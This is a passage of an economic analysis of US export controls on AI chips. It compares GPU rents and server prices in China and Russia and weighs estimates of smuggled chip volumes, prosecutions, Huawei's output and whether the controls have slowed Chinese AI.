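The last line is there because lenders have begun to screen clients themselves. The Business Times reports that banks are asking clients who uses their chips and to prove that they comply with the stricter US rules. A bank that is unsure of the answer may charge more or refuse the loan. Governments are adding paperwork too. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule.

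On these assumptions, staff and higher interest add 11 to 15 cents per GPU-hour, about 2% of the B300's rent. Most of the 53 cents would then be compensation for legal risk and the possible loss of access to new chips. The calculation assumes that the Chinese company would have paid the old rent, which no published contract confirms. If the company had demanded the same 7% reduction as everyone else, the provider would have given up nothing by switching.

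The rule and the sellers' refusals shut out many Chinese customers, and rents changed mainly because GPUs moved from one group of customers to another. Comparing rents before and after the rule is therefore a poor way to measure the cost of screening, even with good data. A rule that required providers to check every customer, but let them serve all who passed, would be a much better test.

### The end of the grace period

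Jain expects offshore rents to keep falling as Asian data centers look for customers in the West. The next large change in rents could come around February 17, 2027, when data centers above the limit must have a licence to keep serving their Chinese customers. If BIS has approved few applications by then, GPUs that Chinese companies were still using in November will also need new renters. Prices may already reflect some of this, because customers in early December could book up to 20,000 GB300s for use from February.

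China has threatened countermeasures, according to Stan. Of the steps it could take, admitting the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would probably affect rents fastest. If the reported 600,000 are there, they outnumber the B300s that 300 megawatts could run by almost four to one, although each H200 is slower. If China admitted them, rents inside China could fall and the price gap could narrow even with the American rule fully in force.

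## Trade records and cloud price lists from Russia and other restricted markets

Most Chinese prices for restricted GPUs come from anonymous traders. The records are better for Russia, which has faced broad Western export controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Customs statistics cover many controlled goods, and some Russian cloud providers publish their Nvidia GPU prices.

### Dividing value by quantity

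Customs offices record what a shipment is worth and usually its weight or the number of items. Economists divide one by the other to get a unit value, which they use as an estimate of the price:

unit value = customs value ÷ quantity

premium = (unit value of sales to Russia ÷ unit value of sales to other buyers) − 1

If Chinese firms sell 1,000 bearings to Russia for $20,000 and 10,000 similar ones to other countries for $100,000, the unit values are $20 and $10, and Russia's premium is 100%. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers mostly use other countries' records of exports to Russia.

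Korhonen and Simola (2025) compared sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones before and after the invasion in *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study. They then looked separately at China and Turkey, which have not joined the sanctions. The median price of sanctioned goods that China sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Press reports compare the 87% rise in China's prices to Russia with a 9% rise elsewhere, but they disagree about which sales the 9% covers. Fortune applies it to sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* applies it to similar goods that China sold to other countries, which fits the study's design better. If Ukrinform is right, the price to Russia rose about 72% relative to the price to others (1.87 ÷ 1.09). Turkish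 prices rose 25–55% relative to Turkey's other exports.

A rise in the value of exports doesn't always mean that more goods were shipped. The value of Chinese ball bearing exports to Russia rose 76% while the quantity fell 13%, so the unit value doubled.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), measures both the size of the premium and its growth. It covers 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's war effort, from integrated circuits to machine tools. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated a monthly price per item for each type and weighted the results by quantity. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did. For most of the war, however, the average price Russia paid across all its suppliers was less than 50% above the world price.

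The two results use different benchmarks. Suppose China's other customers pay $10 for a component, the world average is $30 because Western versions cost more, and Russia pays China $40. Russia's premium is 300% over the price China's other customers pay and 33% over the world average. Russia also paid its non-Chinese suppliers little or no premium on the two most valuable groups of goods, which lowers the overall figure.

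The Bank of Finland's 87% is a change over time, so it does not contradict the 300%. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. If that premium was 100%, a 72% rise in the relative price would have brought the premium to about 240%.

Quantities also matter when judging the controls. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) estimates that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. If prices had risen by half, Russia would have received 40% fewer goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock find a larger drop in import value, of more than half over an extended period. Part of the difference may come from the records used, because Russian customs data were still available for 2023 and could include goods from countries that do not report their own exports. Either way, Russia seems to have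 paid higher prices for fewer goods, which is what effective controls should cause.

Tougher enforcement had no such clear effect on prices. In December 2023, the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, but the premium on Chinese goods did not immediately rise. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premium to change.

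### What customs values miss

The premium on integrated circuits from China was among the smallest of any group, but this is weak evidence about GPU prices because customs code 854231 covers processors and controllers of every kind, including cheap chips for household appliances. Suppose Russia imports 10,000 controllers at $5 each and one AI processor at $20,000. The average unit value is $7. If it imports two AI processors the next month, the unit value rises 29% to $9, although no price has changed. Complete servers would normally come under a code for computers, which has the same problem.

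Statistical cleaning can remove the high prices that would show export controls are working. Because trade data contain many errors, Risinger and Hilgenstock cap each price at the 90th percentile of world prices that month. If the cap for a product were $50,000 and a Russian buyer really paid $120,000, the calculation would use $50,000.

Exporters who fear sanctions have reason to leave a server undeclared or to declare it as an ordinary computer. An undeclared server has no recorded customs value, and a misdeclared one distorts the figures for both products. The KSE data omit the United Arab Emirates and have incomplete figures for Hong Kong. Hong Kong took over much of the processor trade from Western suppliers, so the gap could affect the figures for GPUs more than those for bearings. Customs values also exclude any markup a Russian distributor adds after import.

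*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs data with company accounts, railway shipments and government purchasing contracts. Such records can help researchers follow goods past the border, but they still depend on accurate descriptions of the goods.

### What Russian clouds charge

A cloud price list names a product that customers can rent, so it avoids the worst of the customs problems. Yandex Cloud's *Compute Cloud pricing policy* gives separate hourly prices for GPUs, processor cores and memory in its Russian data centers. Yandex Cloud's *Graphics processing units (GPUs)* lists how much of each comes with a GPU. For the A100, the total is:

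$3.35 for the GPU + 28 cores × $0.0081 + 119 gigabytes × $0.0025 = $3.87 per GPU-hour

As of December 4, 2026, Yandex Cloud's *Platforms* still did not name the chips in the company's two newer platforms. "Gen2" has 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, like the H100, and costs $6.68 an hour in total. "GPU Platform V4" has 141 gigabytes, like the H200, and costs $9.01.

A smaller provider, immers.cloud, rents GPUs from a Moscow data center and lists them by model. Its *Cloud servers with NVIDIA H100* listed one H100 at $3.83 an hour in late November 2026. In August, its *Cloud servers with NVIDIA H200* listed one H200 at $4.74 an hour and eight at $37.34 an hour.

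The fairest comparison is with list prices elsewhere. Nebius listed the H200 at $3.50 from October 2025, and gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026) gives $4.50 for June. For the H100, Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* reports $3.99 to $4.29 at the American provider Lambda and at least $6.88 at AWS. The SemiAnalysis composite for the H100 was $2.82 in spring 2026. Cantech sells cloud services and gpu-cost.pages.dev only collects other companies' prices, so both are weaker sources than a provider's own price list.

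| Russian list price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Benchmark | Dollars per GPU-hour | Russian price relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex V4, probably H200, spring 2026 | 9.01 | Nebius H200, from October 2025 | 3.50 | 158% higher |
| Yandex Gen2, probably H100, from April 30, 2026 | 6.68 | Lambda H100, 2026 | 3.99–4.29 | 56–67% higher |
| Yandex Gen2, probably H100, from April 30, 2026 | 6.68 | AWS H100, 2026 | 6.88 | 3% lower |
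| Yandex Gen2, probably H100, from April 30, 2026 | 6.68 | SemiAnalysis H100 composite, spring 2026 | 2.82 | 137% higher |
| immers.cloud H200, August 2026 | 4.74 | Nebius H200, June 2026 | 4.50 | 5% higher |
| immers.cloud H100, late November 2026 | 3.83 | Median advertised H100 rate, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | 8% higher |

The A100 is missing from the table for want of a benchmark from the same date.

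The result depends on the seller, as it did in China in 2024. Yandex charges nearly twice as much as immers.cloud for what is probably the same chip, partly because large clouds usually charge more than small ones.

Tax could reverse the result for immers.cloud, whose price lists do not show whether it is included. If the prices include Russia's 22% VAT, its H100 costs $3.14 before tax, 11% below the benchmark, and its H200 costs $3.89, 14% below. However, its H100 has the specifications of the slower plug-in version, so it should be cheaper than the H100s in most AI servers.

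The exchange rate matters more for Yandex. Its dollar prices exclude VAT and apply to customers who sign with its Serbian or Dubai company, while customers of its Russian company pay in rubles. Cloud4Y, a competing Russian provider, reports that Yandex charges 1,016.90 rubles an hour for a V4 GPU, including VAT. Without VAT, that is 833.52 rubles, exactly 100 times the dollar price, so Yandex seems to convert at 100 rubles to the dollar. At the rate of about 88 that Cloud4Y uses, Russian customers pay $9.47 an hour before VAT for the GPU alone, 14% more than foreign customers.

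immers.cloud's *GPU cloud servers* offers 10% to 50% off the list price for paying one to six months ahead. With the full discount, an H100 would cost $1.92 an hour, which is less than the $2.40 midpoint for one-year contracts outside Russia in April.

The lists also contain some signs of scarcity. Yandex cuts the price of an A100 by 60% if the customer accepts interruptions, but offers no such discount on the GPUs in its two newer platforms, probably because it has spare A100s but few spare newer chips. It grants access to Gen2 on request, "if technically feasible", and limits a Gen2 cluster to 160 GPUs. A Russian developer may therefore be able to rent a few H100-class GPUs at an affordable price but have no way to rent a thousand.

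New chips also arrive late. immers.cloud's *Pre-order GPU Servers* dates its first H100s to January 2024, its first H200s to September 2025 and its first B300s to September 30, 2026, a year after Nvidia's B300 servers began shipping. The controls may have affected immers.cloud's customers more by delaying access to new chips than by raising prices.

### Server prices in Russia and the missing Iranian price

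Purchase prices for servers are much harder to find than rents. Antipov (2026), in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов*, reported in October that Nvidia servers for Russian AI had reached $1 million, and blamed foreign restrictions and the worldwide shortage. If that was the price of a B300 server, it was about 1.8 times the US price of $550,000, but only 40% of the 17 million yuan that sellers in China were quoting that month. Reselling servers from Russia in China would then have been very profitable, so it is more likely that the Russian figure refers to a cheaper model, that the Chinese quotes were well above what buyers paid, or both.

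Some of the price increase in Russia is unrelated to export controls. CNews's *В России взмыли вверх цены на серверы* (2026) reported in August that ordinary servers had become a quarter more expensive in six months because of the memory shortage, not including a rise in VAT. Rental prices may take longer to rise. In January, the provider Selectel raised its prices by only 5–8% for dedicated servers and 0–2% for cloud servers.

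Evidence on quantities is just as limited. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. At $1.15 to the euro and $300,000 for an H100 server, the price Cloud4Y gives, €100 million would buy fewer than 400 servers. But in November CNews published what appears to be a company notice saying that unofficial imports of GPU servers had fallen sharply from the thousands. Either most of those servers were much cheaper models, or the €100 million figure leaves out a large part of the trade.

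There is no usable price for Iran. Stan's report on the Shenzhen vendor with Russian and Iranian customers does not include the prices either group paid. The vendor's remark suggests that some chips reach Iran and that buyers there compete with Chinese buyers for the same stock. An Iranian who buys in Shenzhen presumably pays at least the local price plus the cost of getting the server home, and also bears the risk of moving it.

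### Why China may be different

Russian demand is tiny compared with Chinese demand. Бевза (2026), in *Дорогие GPU и новые риски*, puts the Russian market for AI cloud services at 65.5 billion rubles in 2025, or about $740 million at 88 rubles to the dollar. A single Tencent contract for B200s in Japan is worth $1.2 billion, though it probably covers several years. A few smugglers could meet most Russian demand without making GPUs noticeably scarcer elsewhere, but Chinese buyers want so many that closing one large route can move the price.

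The controls on Russia and China also differ. A coalition restricts Russia's access to thousands of ordinary industrial goods and threatens the banks that handle payments for them, but the Russian government welcomes the imports. Chinese companies can buy most of those goods freely. They could also rent GPUs offshore, while their own government held up H200 imports.

The largest Russian premiums also reflect China's strength as a supplier. Russia used to buy nearly all its computer-controlled machine tools from Western countries and their allies. It now has almost no supplier except China, so Chinese factories can charge a large premium, nearly 300% by 2025, without taking any unusual risk. Chinese GPU buyers can choose among many competing smugglers and use Huawei chips for some work, so a similar premium in Shenzhen would have different causes.

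The unit-value method would also work less well for GPUs entering China. A Chinese company that sells bearings to Russia generally breaks no Chinese law and can declare them truthfully, but someone who brings a B300 server into Shenzhen without the required approvals has a strong incentive to keep it out of the customs records.

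## Prices set against estimates of how many chips get through

The price of a B300 server in Shenzhen shows how hard it is to bring one more server into China, but it can quintuple whether 1,000 or 10,000 servers arrive that year. Several research groups have estimated how many chips get through, and their figures help in interpreting the prices.

Researchers add up different GPUs by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and an H20 as 0.15. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models.

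### How many chips smugglers bring in

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024. It simulated two kinds of smuggling many times, drawing unknown values at random from plausible ranges. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, a cloud provider set up as a front orders directly from server makers and sends some of the machines on to China.

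As a check, they found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, whose stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s. The check is weak because sellers can exaggerate their stock and several can advertise the same server.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow twice, once from the chips that leave legal supply chains and once from the sellers inside China. The calculation for diverted chips is roughly:

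smuggled chips = allegedly diverted chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Smuggling allegations up to the end of 2025 cover about 282,000 H100e. If half of that reached China, the estimated total smuggled there is 176,000 H100e if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 564,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's range is so wide mainly because it considers all three detection rates possible.

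Epoch AI's seller-side ranges for 2024 have midpoints of about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips sold per vendor. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, about 143,000 were smuggled into China that year. This is very close to the CNAS figure, but Epoch AI took most of these ranges from CNAS.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also starts its simulation of 2025 from the CNAS estimate for 2024, so the three estimates agree partly because they share inputs.

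| Estimate | Period | Smuggled into China | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100e (169,000 chips) | 64,000–419,000 H100e |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100e | 176,000–565,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100e (280,000 chips) | 189,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

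The Financial Times figure of $1 billion in chips over three months of 2025 is a minimum, based on contracts and filings that reporters saw. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips, a third of its estimate for an average quarter that year. Those three months were unusual because the United States had just blocked the H20 and buyers were looking for replacements.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 a server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 GPUs, or a fifth of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for those two years. Importers seem to have declared at least some of the servers to Chinese customs, while exporters in Malaysia hid the destination. Some of the difference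 may have innocent causes, such as goods that changed hands in a third country.

The lowest count comes from C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that searches public records. It found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, so its count is good evidence that the trade exists but reveals very little about its size.

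### What the prosecutions add up to

US prosecutors have alleged much larger sums. The Supermicro case concerns $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 GPUs, or $250,000 for every eight. The same money would have bought half as many GPUs at late-2025 B300 prices. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, although Epoch AI infers from its wording that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips got there.

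The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the Earthmade case. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, and that one order of 27 servers came to about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. The arrest came about two years after the alleged shipments and five months after Epoch AI published its estimate, so the case is an example of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI had to allow for by guessing.

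The two cases total $2.8 billion. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions and mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Inspections can also mislead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts that the Supermicro defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

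The totals depend on very few cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that US officials suspect, account for 89% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. No court has ruled on either case. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the firm imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia could find at the firm's sites. One new case can also change an estimate substantially, as it did when the Supermicro charges became public and ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

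### Permitted, Chinese-made and offshore chips

Smuggling is only one source of Chinese computing power, and probably not the largest. ChinaTalk's estimates, from spring 2026, divide it as follows:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Offshore rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
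| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started instead from how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and reached 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, but Corvino admits to a lot of guessing and warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

The legal imports include nearly 1.5 million H20s sold between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, a rate of more than a million a year. A report that Chinese firms bought a million Nvidia GPUs in a year may therefore describe mostly permitted chips. A million H20s equal only 150,000 H100e, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2024.

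Offshore rental is the most uncertain part of the table. ChinaTalk added up known data center projects, the largest of which ByteDance and Oracle share in Johor, Malaysia, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracts chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to the leading American AI developers, which leaves about 9 million for rent. Press reports of actual Chinese rentals gave a lower bound of 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that.

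The November 2026 rule may have removed a large part of this capacity. The freed capacity could run roughly 158,000 B300s. If each counts as 2.5 H100e, like the B200, they total about 395,000 H100e, or almost 40% of ChinaTalk's median for offshore rental.

### Prices and quantities from 2024 to 2026

With these estimates, each year can go into the table of price and quantity changes from the theory section, though with varying confidence:

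| Year | Price gap for servers | Smuggled chips | Most likely cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Narrowed | Many more than in 2023 | Easier supply; fairly firm |
| 2025 | Narrowed further | Probably more again | Easier supply; less firm |
| 2026 | Widened greatly | Reportedly fewer, but no estimate exists | Tighter supply, or demand outgrowing supply; undecided |

Other evidence supports a rise in the number of smuggled chips in 2024. Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee said he had found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. The Financial Times article that reported cheap A100 rentals also quoted a Chinese founder who thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Enforcement was weak. CNAS estimates that three smuggling cases alone made about $140 million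 in profit, while BIS had $55 million a year for export enforcement. The 22% fall in H100 server prices is better evidence of easier smuggling than the rental discount, which is poor evidence by itself because overbuilt data centers also pushed rents down.

It took a lot of smuggling to keep prices down because legal purchases had been large. Chinese firms bought about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s in the year before the United States banned those chips in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024. Smugglers thus roughly replaced the supply that the ban had cut off, and H20s added to it, so one would expect a small premium.

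Where 2025 ranks is less certain because the ranges for the two years overlap. Much of the growth also came from better chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips rose by two-thirds, while its estimate of their computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), tripled.

The price gap certainly widened in 2026, but nobody has published an estimate of how many chips got through that year. Traders blame the smuggling crackdown for the wider gap, and Tom's Hardware also mentions a customs freeze, which would be a Chinese restriction rather than an American one. In April, Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling but called the outlook unclear.

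The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for at most 21% of the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 (141,000 of 663,000 H100e). If losing it cut supply by 21% and demand stayed the same, the price would rise by 27% at a demand elasticity of 1 and by 60% at an elasticity of 0.5. The Chinese price of a B300 server rose by 75% between late 2025 and April 2026. The scheme's share of B300s may have been larger than its share of all chips, since prosecutors say it grew and moved to newer hardware, but higher demand or other restrictions probably also contributed to the price rise.

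For the whole year, demand matters at least as much. Chinese demand for AI computing grew about fivefold in the year to March 2026, according to the state research institute's estimate, and the price of a B300 server also rose about fivefold by December. If demand for smuggled servers grew at the same rate, the number arriving would depend on elasticity:

| Elasticity of demand | Smuggled servers compared with a year earlier |
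|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many |
| 1 | About the same |
| 2 | About a fifth as many |

The figures cover different periods, and demand for smuggled servers may not follow demand for all computing. But the calculation shows that smuggling could have grown despite a price five times as high. The rental rule could even help smugglers, because some of the B300s that Stan found on the resale market could end up in Shenzhen.

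### High prices as a sign of success

Supporters of the controls can argue that nobody would pay several times the American price if the ban were easy to evade. King concludes that the controls appear to be working on the whole, because Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much computing power as American ones in 2026. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

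The controls explain only part of that difference. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably own less even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

The premium on smuggled servers also overstates how much extra Chinese companies pay for the average foreign chip. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up 23% of the foreign computing power available to these companies, and the rest is legal or offshore. If smuggled chips cost 50% extra, as B200 servers did in mid-2025, and the others cost nothing extra, the average premium is about 12%. A company that needs one more B300 server in December 2026 still faces the full markup. The high price is therefore good evidence that adding computing power inside China has become expensive, but it applies to few of the chips already in use.

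### Open sale as a sign of failure

Ferreira attributes the continued availability of Blackwell servers in Shenzhen to uneven enforcement and gray-market trading. Banned chips have also been found in the network of China Telecom, a major state-owned carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Open sale is a poor test of whether export controls work, because sellers advertised openly in 2024, when the premium was small, and still do now that it is several hundred percent. As Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers have little reason to hide from the local police. A better test is how many chips buyers can get, and at what price.

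The answer also depends on what the controls are for. CNAS wrote in 2023 that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, and every later estimate is far above that. If the aim is to keep the chips from military researchers, even a small number of smuggled chips matters. Most of the universities and institutes in the C4ADS records have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, and they paid only about $30,000 per chip.

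If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, smuggling looks less damaging, though not trivial. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's computing power, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is fair on a global scale. But those chips would make up roughly a third of the computing power inside China.

A stronger argument that export controls have failed is that the chips matter less than US policymakers think. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued this in *Whack-a-Chip* when Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then one of the best openly available language models. Tencent had trained it on H20s, which were legal to sell to China at the time. The model divides its work among smaller specialized parts. Tencent trained it with lower-precision numbers, which take less memory and time, and used software to spread the training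 across many GPUs. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had eroded the American advantage and that restricting one chip after another was futile.

They were right that Chinese companies would keep producing competitive models. But they overstated the H20's performance, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's when the chip does only about 15% as many operations per second. American developers can also use the same software methods on better chips. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, describes a steady increase in offshore training from April 2025, when Washington blocked the H20. Chinese companies would hardly have moved training abroad, or paid 7 million yuan for a smuggled server a year later, if efficient software had made advanced chips unnecessary.

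### Who bears the cost

A third view is that large companies rent abroad while small ones pay Shenzhen prices or go without. The chip quantities up to November 2026 support this. Tencent's contract in Japan alone gave it the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s, or 8% of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance have used offshore chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do this because of the delay in communicating with the chips.

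State-linked Chinese entities looked abroad, as large private firms did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

The November rule is aimed at large companies such as ByteDance and requires no licence for small rentals, but its burden may shift to start-ups. Start-ups also lose access when sellers refuse to supply any provider with Chinese customers. Large companies have more money to bid for the chips that remain inside China, and may outbid start-ups for them.

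### The move to Chinese chips

High Nvidia prices should make Chinese chips more attractive, and their sales are growing. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

A cost comparison suggests when the incentive to buy Huawei chips instead became strong. In a report on Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar on paper. The two chips are equal on this measure when a B300 costs $135,000, or about $1.1 million for a server with eight. Gray-market prices reached that level in spring 2026. At the $3 million asked for a server in December, the Huawei chip does almost three times as many operations per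 dollar. Huawei's weaker software reduces this advantage in practice, and a buyer of single chips also has to pay for the rest of the server.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, limits how much Huawei can respond to this incentive. The United States restricts exports of this memory and of the machines for making advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. With Chinese-made memory alone, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. Forkast doubts that Huawei can make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory.

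*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reaches a similar result on assumptions generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei produced two million chips in 2026, they would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. CFR uses this to argue against loosening the controls, but the production figures do not depend on that position.

Still, a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot for China. Huawei's expected production in 2026 exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for everything smuggled through 2025, but the usefulness of Huawei's chips depends on the task. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the main training of large ones.

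Scarcity has therefore probably moved some ordinary work to Huawei, and the extra revenue may help the company improve. Beijing's preference for domestic chips would have pushed buyers toward Huawei even without a price gap. For now, memory supply limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so an even higher B300 price would mostly lengthen the queue for Huawei's chips.

### Whether Chinese AI has slowed

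These prices and estimates don't show that Chinese AI is progressing more slowly than it would without the controls. A high price may come from fast-growing demand, which is often a sign of success. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, describes computing power in China as scarce and Chinese developers as catching up with American ones.

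Catching up does not prove that the controls failed, either. Suppose better methods triple what a developer can do with each GPU every year, and its total computing power doubles each year under the controls but would quadruple without them. What it can do with its GPUs then grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, so its models improve quickly even though the controls have halved the growth. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and a slowdown of this kind would be hard to see from outside.

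People in the industry report a shortage of computing power. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after ten days among Chinese AI companies, concludes that the shortage was holding them back. Such reports bear more directly on whether export controls are working than server prices do, but companies that want more chips and an excuse for weaker models have reasons to stress the shortage.

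Better evidence would include how much computing power each developer had each year, including offshore, and how it divided that power between training and serving customers. It would also include an estimate of how much computing power each developer could have afforded at American prices. Internal plans showing that a company shrank or postponed a training run because it could not get GPUs would be more convincing than a late release, which can have many causes.

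The end of the grace period in February 2027 may allow a direct comparison between Chinese developers that will lose large offshore leases and those that have licences or enough GPUs at home. If the first group's models kept pace with the second's before then but fall behind over the following year, that would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown than another rise in the price of a B300.
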